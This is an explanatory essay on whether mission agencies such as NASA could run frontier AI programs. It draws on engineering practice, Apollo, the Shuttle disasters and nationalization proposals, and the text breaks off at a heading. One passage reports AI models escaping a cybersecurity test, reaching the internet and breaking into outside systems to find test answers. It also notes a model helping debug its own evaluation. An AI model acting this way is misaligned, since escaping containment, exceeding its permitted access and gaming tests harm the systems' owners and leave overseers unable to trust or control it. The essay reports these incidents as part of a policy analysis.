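# Can Mission-Oriented Engineering Agencies Run Frontier Software Programs Safely?

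## What mission agencies do, and what running a frontier software program involves

A mission agency is a public body that develops technology to reach a goal the government has assigned to it, rather than to sell the technology or advance knowledge in general. The best-known American examples are NASA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department, whose engineering traditions come from rockets, weapons and reactors. Some people want agencies like these to build or govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, while others think the agencies' habits suit that work badly. The disagreement depends partly on how the agencies' engineers work and partly on what it would mean for an agency to "run" an AI program.

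A company develops technology to sell it. A regulator sets rules for the people who build technology and checks that they follow them, but builds little or nothing itself. A science funder pays researchers, mostly at universities, and lets them choose many of their own questions. A mission agency starts from a goal, such as putting a telescope in orbit or keeping a warhead reliable, and works back to the science and hardware the goal needs. It often hires companies to do the building, but the agency writes the requirements and accepts or rejects the result.

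Most federal research money supports the missions of the agencies that distribute it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The figures below show how the agencies' spending differs, in billions of dollars for fiscal year 2024. They come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and experimental development*, where "development" means work directed at new or better products and processes.

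| Body | Total R&D | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 97.9 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 84.7 |
| Energy Department | 16.9 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| NASA | 10.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| National Science Foundation (science funder) | 7.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (regulator) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

NASA runs the civil space program and aeronautics research. The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, equips and directs the armed forces. The Energy Department's official mission, as quoted in the National Academies' *Agency Missions*, is to address the country's "energy, environmental and nuclear challenges", and much of that work happens in its 17 national laboratories. Part of the Energy Department also works much like a science funder. Its Office of Science puts nearly all of its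 $6.7 billion into basic research, while the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons spends about 3 percent of its research money that way.

### The engineering life cycle

Engineers in these agencies take a system through roughly the same steps. NASA's software engineering requirements (2022) allow each project to go through them once in order or repeat them in short rounds, but the expected steps are the same either way. For example, a hypothetical chemical plant might want a computer to control the valve that feeds catalyst into a reactor. More catalyst speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and too much heat wrecks the reactor.

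The team first writes requirements, which state what the controller must do clearly enough for someone else to check. For example, the controller shall close the catalyst valve within half a second of the reactor passing 180 degrees. Together, the requirements make up the specification, a written statement of what the system must do. Some requirements come from the users. Others come from hazard analysis, a systematic search for system states that could lead to harm, such as an open valve on an overheating reactor, and for ways to prevent them. NASA has projects record which requirement addresses which hazard, and which test covers which requirement, so that gaps are visible.

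During design, engineers decide where the thermometers go, which piece of software compares the readings, and which piece drives the valve. NASA also requires safety-critical software to start in a known safe state (here, with the valve shut) and to reject out-of-sequence commands that could cause a hazard. An operator must take two independent actions to override the software.

Programmers then write the code, test each piece separately and run tools that scan for defects. Before formal testing begins, the team puts the software under configuration control, which means that people record and approve every change so that the tested version is the version in use.

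Verification checks that the controller meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists four methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. For the valve, a tester might feed in a false reading of 181 degrees and time the closure. Safety-critical code must meet a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the program sends the "close" command if the valve is open and either the temperature or the pressure is high. Those three conditions allow eight combinations, but four runs are enough. In the first, the valve is open, both readings are normal, and the program does nothing. In the second, only the temperature is high, and in the third, only the pressure is. The valve is open in both, and the program sends the command. In the fourth, the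 temperature is high but the valve is already shut, and the program does nothing. The method works because a programmer wrote the decision as explicit conditions that a tester can list.

Developers often verify their own work, so NASA adds independent verification and validation (IV&V) on its most important projects. In IV&V, the same checks are done by people who answer to neither the developer nor the project manager. Their independence has to be technical, managerial and financial. A project needs a decision from NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance to get relief from this rule.

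Validation checks that the controller does what its users need by having typical users operate it in realistic conditions. In the Defense Department's version, operational testing, real users try a military system before the department fields it in quantity. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a reactor case that Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety, described forty years ago. The requirement was that if a fault occurred, the computer should "leave all controlled variables as they were". The engineers meant the temperature and the pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the catalyst valve's setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the valve stayed where it was and the reactor overheated. Checking the code against the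 programmers' reading would have found nothing wrong.

A project must pass formal reviews, called stage gates, before moving from one phase to the next. NASA's glossary names many of them, including the critical design review, which has to show that the design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, and the flight readiness review, which comes before launch. A named official makes the decision at each gate, and a single outstanding requirement can hold a project back until the team has dealt with it.

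Operation is the longest phase, and the checks continue through it because people keep changing the system. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company initially explained that it had validated its code in February and had released only data the night before. NASA requires acceptance tests for newly loaded data and rules as well as for code.

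### Wear, design faults and missing specifications

A valve can stick because its seal has corroded, even if nobody made a mistake. Some seals wear out sooner than others. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) describes how, when systems were mostly electromechanical, engineers could test a design almost exhaustively and remove its errors before use, which left random wear-out as the main problem in service. The remedy is redundancy, which means duplicating a component so that a backup works when one copy fails. If one valve sticks once in a thousand demands, two valves on the same pipe will both stick about once in a million, provided that they fail independently. But if both seals came from one bad batch, a single fault disables both valves, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

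Software does not corrode. Holloway (2015), a NASA engineer's note titled *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, explains that a program does not handle a sequence of inputs properly one day and then mishandle the identical sequence in the identical environment the next. If the program goes wrong, the error was there from the start and a particular input exposed it. A second computer running the same program gives no protection against such an error, because it has the same error and receives the same readings. *GURU* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems for mission-critical engineering, reports that these shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is design diversity, meaning backups that differ in design.

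The contrast is rough. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, points out that complex hardware has design faults too, and that counting only physical decay misses them. Engineers also disagree about whether statistics made for worn-out parts apply to programs. Those who think they do argue that the inputs that expose a design fault arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the practice of predicting software failures with techniques for random hardware failures.

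Design faults can also be in the specification rather than the code. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six people. Much of its software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20, whose hardware had kept the same flaws from being dangerous. Leveson concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in a context, and that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She bases this claim on thirty years of investigating accidents and reading accident reports, but the article gives no count.

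A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. Suppose the plant replaces its valve controller with a learned system. Engineers gather ten years of records of what skilled operators did at each temperature and pressure. A training procedure then adjusts thousands of numbers in the software, called weights, until its choices resemble the operators'. Nobody has written rules for how much catalyst to add and when, and people often use training because nobody could write such rules.

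So it becomes hard to state what would count as a failure. NASA's glossary defines failure as the inability to perform a required function "within specified limits", and most of what the new controller does has no such limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that most verification needs a specification to start from, whatever the technique. Machines with learned parts rarely have a complete one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck", with requirements scattered through regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations.

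Engineers can still specify some behavior, such as requiring that the valve close above 180 degrees, and try to prove that the controller will always comply. But such requirements are "notoriously difficult to check" on deep neural networks, according to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), because the proofs often depend on simplified assumptions or very heavy computation. The training data can also be incomplete. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had moved its monitoring into a central control room, and found that this gave less control than the managers had expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by walking around and noticing a change in sound or the smell of oil. A controller trained on the plant's temperature and pressure logs would never receive those signals.

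Frontier AI is the extreme case, because one model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will ask of it. Developers do write rules for their models, but checking a rule such as "be helpful without assisting a crime" takes judgment in each case, whereas a half-second time limit can simply be measured. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers, and Holloway allowed that his description might strictly hold only for deterministic software. Shaw thinks that assurances about such systems can only be probabilistic. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see less that is new here. They argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents have always happened in systems where every component met its specification, so engineers could never establish safety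 one component at a time.

### Four meanings of "run"

People who want an agency to run frontier AI can mean four different jobs.

An agency could train the model. It would gather the data, hire the researchers, buy or borrow the computing power and own the resulting weights, and it or its contractors would handle every phase of the model's life cycle. Proposals to nationalize AI companies would reach the same result by taking over firms that already do this.

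The agency could instead buy a model and deploy it, as the chemical plant might buy its controller from a supplier. The agency then writes requirements for its own use and is responsible for validating the model in its own setting. NASA already requires bought software to be verified and validated to the same level as software developed for the purpose, and it requires electronic access to source code that developers write for its projects. Commercial AI vendors usually don't share a model's weights or training data, which makes it harder for the buyer to check the model.

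Testing is a narrower job. The agency checks whether models that others built have dangerous abilities or are fit for a particular use, and reports what it finds. It can block a release over a bad result only if someone else gives it the power to do so.

The last job is to oversee the builders by writing rules, inspecting, licensing, and halting work that breaks the terms. This is a regulator's work, and the United States has a precedent in nuclear power for keeping it separate from an agency's mission. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done the regulating since 1975.

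An agency's record in one of these jobs is weak evidence of how well it would do another. Good flight software is evidence that an agency can build software, but much weaker evidence that it can judge what a company has built.

### What "safely" covers

Accidents are harms that nobody intended, like the overheated reactor. Safety engineers distinguish the loss from the hazard, which is the state of the system that comes before it. Kroll and colleagues stress that engineers can design a hazard away before anyone gets hurt.

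Misuse is intentional harm, such as a saboteur commanding a valve to open or a criminal using an AI model to write an attack on a bank's computers. Theft means that an outsider copies the system. Thieves targeting frontier AI would want the file of weights, because it would let them run the model without the developer's safeguards. Agencies rely on security work more than on safety engineering to protect against both misuse and theft, and NASA has separate rules on unauthorized access and on detecting hostile actions.

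Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The valve controller doesn't pose this danger, because it does one thing and anyone can turn it off. Many people who worry about frontier AI put loss of control first. But Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly from hypothetical future inventions, because they think it draws attention away from how real systems fail.

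Agencies are already taking on some of this work in 2026. The Department of Energy is bringing its laboratories together with companies and universities in the Genesis Mission, an AI program for science and national security, and announced new funding for the program in March. The Congressional Research Service reports that, for the same fiscal year, Congress raised the Defense Department's research funding by $4.9 billion and cut NASA's by $400 million.

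## The case for putting frontier AI under a mission agency

Some on the American left want the government to take frontier AI away from billionaires. Others, mostly concerned with defense, want the country to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, warned other executives in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not expect that to happen (Kahn, 2026, *The Pentagon’s fight with Anthropic was the first real test*).

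### The proposals

The fullest plan for turning AI companies into public bodies comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they recall that the founders of both companies feared what Google and Meta would do with AI and promised to develop it for everyone's benefit. Market incentives then began to shape the new companies too. The companies' models cost a great deal to train, lose value within months and compete with free ones, so they may never make lasting profits.

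If investors reach that conclusion and the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and paid civil-service salaries. The computing would run like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. None of those countries has built one of the world's most capable models, and the plan depends on a collapse that had not happened by early December 2026.

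Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, would have the government seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He reposted the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), adding that this was "a sovereignty question" and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to do it. That 1950 law lets the president put the Defense Department first in line for goods needed for national security.

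Ackerman had already described the law's limits in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the law's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman conceded that the government might only be able to get contracts on nearly confiscatory terms. The Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, which is a problem for a plan to pay nothing.

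The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for, makes its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI suppliers a "DX" rating, which obliges them to fill the rated orders before any others. The companies would therefore still build the systems, and neither measure addresses safety.

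US officials have adopted the comparison to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the phrase as a sign of how nuclear analogies are misleading policy. The November 2025 order that created the Energy Department's Genesis Mission describes the mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition".

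In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, think that Apollo is a better model for an AGI project than the Manhattan Project. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4 percent of the country's annual output, which would be $100 billion a year today, or about nine times what NASA spent on all its research and development in 2024. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single product, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its guidance and propulsion work had many other uses. Chessen and Martell expect a secret AGI project to lose the public's trust, as nuclear power did, and to provoke a militarized race with China.

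The proposed program would have seven aims: spreading AI through the economy, building civilian uses such as health care, funding technical approaches that companies neglect, researching safety and security, collecting national data, producing more energy, and conducting diplomacy with China. Only the safety and security research is directly about making AI safe, although the diplomacy might reduce the pressure to hurry. The proposal also makes Apollo sound broader than it was. Apollo was also a race against a rival, but it had one goal, a Moon landing that anyone with a television could watch, whereas nobody has defined AGI that clearly.

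### Five reasons to prefer an agency

Together, these writers and others give five reasons for putting an agency in charge: it has no profit motive, has experience with secrets, answers to the public, can stop work, and has a tradition of testing. Some of these are reasons to expect safer AI, while others would hold even if the AI were no safer.

The absence of a profit motive is partly a safety argument, because a lab without investors does not have to release a model before a competitor does. Schneier and Sanders think a public lab could limit training according to its costs and benefits, and could aim to be useful instead of trying to replace people with AGI. But the case for public ownership is often also about fairness. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the idea that the public should own AI because companies built it out of humanity's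 collective work. That claim would still apply if the models were perfectly safe. An agency can also have its own reasons to rush, and the program that the China commission proposed would exist to race.

Experience in keeping secrets can help prevent theft, which matters for both safety and national power. Chessen and Martell expected that a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027, which would make it a national asset worth protecting. Defense and weapons agencies already vet their staff and isolate their networks. But Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied an American design. Secrecy can also hide safety problems. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' objections. Chessen and Martell doubt that anyone can contain AGI knowledge now that the methods have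 spread around the world. Their doubt applies less to a finished model's weights, which the owner can guard as a file even when the methods are widely known.

Accountability is mainly about who has the right to decide. "We are not elected", Altman wrote, adding that people should be terrified of a private company settling the most important ethical questions. Kahn finds this persuasive in principle but much less so in practice. Congress passed no federal AI law in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, and military secrecy makes oversight difficult. He was writing about a dispute in which Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its models than the government did and would not let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and then labeled the company a supply chain risk.

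Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning about the few company heads who decide alone to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But she adds that power over nuclear weapons is not spread very widely either, since the American president has sole authority to launch them.

The authority to stop is the step most directly about safety. Ackerman complains that, under a bill Anthropic has drafted, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. An agency that owned the model could stop work at any sign of trouble, but it might not. The United States began its sprint for the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, but Hitler had decided against a sprint in June 1942, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts. The American project continued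 after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and produced the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August.

A public lab cannot stop anybody else's project. Schneier and Sanders (2026) seem to accept this. Their June essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, describes public AI as a complement to the direct regulation of private companies.

People concerned mainly with national power can do without most of these steps. Benson Pham, a student writing in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, wants the United States to win the race for AGI and opposes state control. He points out that President Roosevelt armed the country in 1940 without nationalizing Detroit's factories. Pham proposes a consortium, with a private-sector majority on its board, that would speed up power connections, share computing and pay for research that no single company would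 fund, such as standards for evaluating models. It could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. If such a consortium can deliver the speed, the case for agency control has to rest on safety or fairness.

### Apollo as the model

The fullest defense of the tradition of testing is a 2026 essay also titled *Moonshot Safety*, with the subtitle *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*. The essay is written for AI companies and does not propose replacing them with an agency. But its evidence is NASA's record, and the case for having a mission agency run frontier AI depends on that record being good.

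The essay's main example is the Apollo 1 fire of 27 January 1967, which killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a countdown inside the capsule. Engineers had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. But technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inward, so rising pressure held it shut. NASA flew no crew for the next twenty months. It fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, added nitrogen to the cabin's air for launch and removed much of the flammable material. According to the essay, Apollo 11 could not have succeeded without this pause.

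The halt is good evidence that an agency can stop when its political leaders are impatient. However, it came after three deaths, not because a review had caught the hazard. It also applied only to crewed flights, and NASA launched three uncrewed Apollo missions between November 1967 and April 1968. The essay's claim that the Soviet Union "did not pause" is wrong about crewed flights. After a parachute failure killed the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in April 1967, the Soviets waited 18 months before flying another cosmonaut.

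NASA skipped several steps in Apollo's sequence of tests, contrary to the essay's stronger claim that "No step was skipped." Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had planned to test the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, one stage at a time, starting with a live first stage and dummy upper stages. In late 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed spaceflight, told them to fly the complete rocket on its first launch, because the slower method would miss President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. That launch, in November 1967, went well. NASA put three astronauts on the third launch, although on the second, in April 1968, the rocket had shaken violently along its length, two of the second stage's five engines had shut down early, and the third stage had failed to restart.

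That flight was Apollo 8. Under the original plan, the next crew after Apollo 7 would have tested the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, in orbit around the Earth. But the module was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might send people around the Moon first. In August 1968 George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without a lunar module. NASA later dropped a planned rehearsal in a high Earth orbit. The danger of the change became clear in 1970, when an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 and its crew survived by using the engine and air of their lunar module, which Apollo 8 did not carry.

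So the schedule did change Apollo's steps, but NASA's engineers usually knew what question a skipped flight would have answered and could get much of the answer another way. They had fired every Saturn V stage on the ground and tested a cure for the shaking there too, and NASA approved the trip to the Moon only after Apollo 7 had flown safely. The Soviets also launched their Moon rocket, the N1, complete on its first flight, but they had never fired its first stage's 30 engines together on the ground, and all four launches failed. Engineers can measure an engine's thrust and vibration on a test stand, but a lab that wants to drop a safety test for a new AI model would first have to know what that test could have revealed.

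The essay's argument is stronger on the question of who evaluates the models. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software used to evaluate that same model. The essay proposes that no model take part in its own evaluation without an independent review, that outside evaluators get at least 60 business days, and that an independent body have the power to halt work. These are sensible rules that an agency could impose on itself, but a regulator could also impose them on a company.

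### Challenger and Columbia

The main objection to relying on NASA's tradition is that the agency that halted Apollo later launched the Space Shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had found eroded O-rings on used boosters for years, although the design allowed for no erosion. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers disputed the evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the Shuttle launched in near-freezing weather.

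The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had first suspected them of breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers analyzed the damage, judged that enough margin remained and took that judgment through the flight readiness review, a formal stage gate. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. *Moonshot Safety* uses the term but puts more weight on managers who overruled engineers under pressure. In Vaughan's account, pressure had already shaped what both groups considered normal, and the engineers who objected the night before the launch had accepted erosion at earlier reviews.

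The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that, by the managers' estimate, NASA could fly a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also found that managers had claimed a safety factor of three after gas burned a third of the way through an O-ring, although the ring was not supposed to burn at all. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

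NASA had no shareholders, but it had told Congress and its customers that the Shuttle would fly often. It planned 24 flights a year and flew nine in 1985. The promised flight rate put much of the same pressure on NASA that a profit motive puts on a company.

NASA's defenders can reply that it learned from Challenger, but it lost a second Shuttle and crew in 2003. After Challenger, the agency grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator. In 1993 it opened a center for independent verification and validation. The Shuttle flew 87 times without losing a crew before Columbia's launch in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and seven more people died.

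The resemblance is hard to explain away. The Shuttle's specification forbade foam debris, but foam had fallen on so many flights that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan advised, concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Some managers had a screensaver counting down to a space station construction deadline.

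After Columbia, NASA gave engineers a line of authority separate from the program managers, and the Shuttle's last 22 flights all came home. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because if the chance of disaster had stayed at 1 in 68 per flight, 22 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 72 percent of the time. NASA's managers also had trouble again with the next generation of spacecraft. In a 2026 report on Boeing's Starliner capsule, investigators faulted the agency's leadership as well as the hardware.

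The public knows about the O-rings, the 1 in 100,000 risk estimate and the screensaver because outside investigators questioned NASA's engineers and published what they found. This is the Shuttle's strongest support for the accountability argument, and a secret program like the Manhattan Project would lose most of that accountability. But the investigators arrived after each accident, and NASA could repair the Shuttle and fly again. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

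## The case for keeping agencies out, and the case for limiting them to testing

Most opponents of a government AI project argue that politicians would end up making the technical decisions, or that the people who can build frontier models would not work for an agency. Few base their case on the Challenger or Columbia disasters. Another group agrees that agencies would make poor builders but wants them to test, buy or supervise what companies build.

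### Political control

Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He was responding to several proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or splitting profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and the share deals "soft" nationalization, and he rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competing firms.

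His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas and the bad ones fail. If the government owned AI, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also sees a threat to free speech, which could arise, for example, when state-owned chatbots answer questions about politics.

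*The government has no business in AI*, a Washington Examiner op-ed from the same month, describes the politics that might follow. Legislators would fight to have a public data center in their district, or to keep it out. Congress attached extra conditions to its CHIPS Act subsidies for chip factories, and a later administration could similarly insist on union staff or American-made equipment in every public data center.

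The Shuttle lends this worry some support. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail, so it had to build them in segments, with the kind of joint that failed on Challenger. Aerojet, a losing bidder, had proposed a booster without those joints. Critics have long suspected that politics helped Utah win the contract, though nobody has proved it.

Thierer also appeals to the history of communications technology, which is less one-sided than he suggests. The federal government took over the telephone companies during the First World War and raised rates before handing the companies back in 1919. But the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded.

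Thierer's argument bears on safety only indirectly. Firms that try many ideas learn from their many mistakes, which works well when a mistake leads only to a refund but badly when a model escapes its operators' control. He would address concerns about AI through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His case against ownership does not rule out a government testing office.

### Who would do the work

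Glenn Lockwood worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving into the AI infrastructure business. In October 2024 he published *A critique of the call for public AI*, a line-by-line response to a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The report proposed that the government own and operate cloud computing, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities.

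Lockwood objects that the report treats expertise as something a bigger budget can readily buy. He thinks people will keep leaving government for industry until it can offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. To compete on pay, an agency would have to give its top AI staff more than the president's salary of $400,000 a year. If it trained its own experts instead, companies would hire them away.

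He also objects to the duplication. Most of the money in AI goes into data centers and model training, which companies already pay for. Tools for veterans' benefits or food programs cost far less, and the government could build them on top of what exists. He thinks the comparison with Apollo fails too. The government led the way to the Moon because nobody could make money by going there, whereas companies already sell AI.

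Events since 2024 have supported parts of this argument. Lockwood asked what would happen to a public data center when Congress failed to pass a budget. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security shut down for 75 days and furloughed the staff of CISA, its cybersecurity agency, which had already lost about a third of its workforce to budget cuts. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, describe this damage and want the government to repair it. They also cite an estimate that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time. That figure exaggerates the gap because it compares a whole industry with one small program, but an agency would struggle to close even a gap a hundred times smaller.

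The evidence on hiring is more mixed. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, has hired top technical people at salaries below the private sector's. So a clear mission can make up for some of the difference in pay. But testing a model takes far fewer people than building one, and the institute does not compete with the companies. The objection also applies less to Schneier and Sanders's plan, which would begin only after the AI companies had collapsed, when their researchers would have fewer other offers.

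Lockwood was too confident about how companies behave. He asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical product from the government over a disagreement, and he could not picture a successful company doing so. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use of its models comes close to an example, although it was a dispute over terms and not a total withdrawal.

He also wrote that the industry "is not this carefree and reckless" in answer to the fear that companies would release a superintelligence without enough testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test. They used an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. In August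 Meta reported that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited an outside service while the security firm Irregular was testing the model. Both escapes happened before anyone would have had to decide on a release. They are evidence of weak containment, not of the careless release that Lockwood said was unlikely, but they make it harder to trust that the companies are careful.

His case against public ownership also depends on two conflicting views of the AI business. He says the industry has no clear path to profit when he argues that monopolies are not forming, but he says AI is profitable when he argues that the government has no need to step in. If the companies never become profitable, his comparison with the Moon program no longer supports his case.

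### Companies build, and the government steers

Thierer and Lockwood both reject a government that builds its own models, but Lockwood favors partnership. He points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have funded national computing through contractors for decades. For example, UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and firms such as IBM and HPE build the laboratories' machines.

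Another group of observers expects partnership to turn into control. In 2024 they predicted, without recommending it, what they called soft nationalization, using the phrase more broadly than Thierer does. The federal government would gradually tighten its hold on AI companies as its national security concerns grew. It might start with reports on new models and early access to them. Later it might station officials inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors, or require a license for large training runs. It would take full ownership only as a last resort, because the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars and lesser controls would give officials most of what they want.

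Two years on, the forecast looks roughly right about direction but wrong about order, since officials have discussed buying shares in the companies while testing is still voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. More than a month later, it had not published the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

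The government could go further without a new law. The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition property, but Frazier and Rozenshtein identify two parts that still work. Section 705 lets the president survey companies about the country's industrial capacity. Frazier and Rozenshtein would use it every quarter to learn what the labs' best models can do, including models used only internally. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Under such an agreement, rival labs could promise each other not to release models with certain abilities, which might otherwise break antitrust law.

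Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wants the government to manage the effort more actively. His *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) proposes a program modeled on the partnership that sped up COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The government would define a goal and write the tests for it, pay for some risky research, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and control what they disclose. The goal would be an AI system that does machine-learning research well enough to make ten years of progress in one.

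Laye draws on a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants doubted that the government could manage AI development as it had managed the Manhattan Project, because AI talent is specialized and dispersed and because private companies already lead the field. They also found that the companies were poorly protected against foreign spies, whereas Lockwood had claimed that the labs guard their work at least as well as classified facilities do.

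Operation Warp Speed worked partly because of the Food and Drug Administration, which Laye's plan leaves out. The companies ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and the agency, which had no part in making the vaccines, could refuse to authorize them. It had also announced in advance that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. AI has no such regulator and no agreed equivalent of that threshold. Laye is certain that his plan would succeed within a year but offers no evidence. The plan is mainly about speed, and theft is the only safety problem it addresses directly.

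### The two testing institutes

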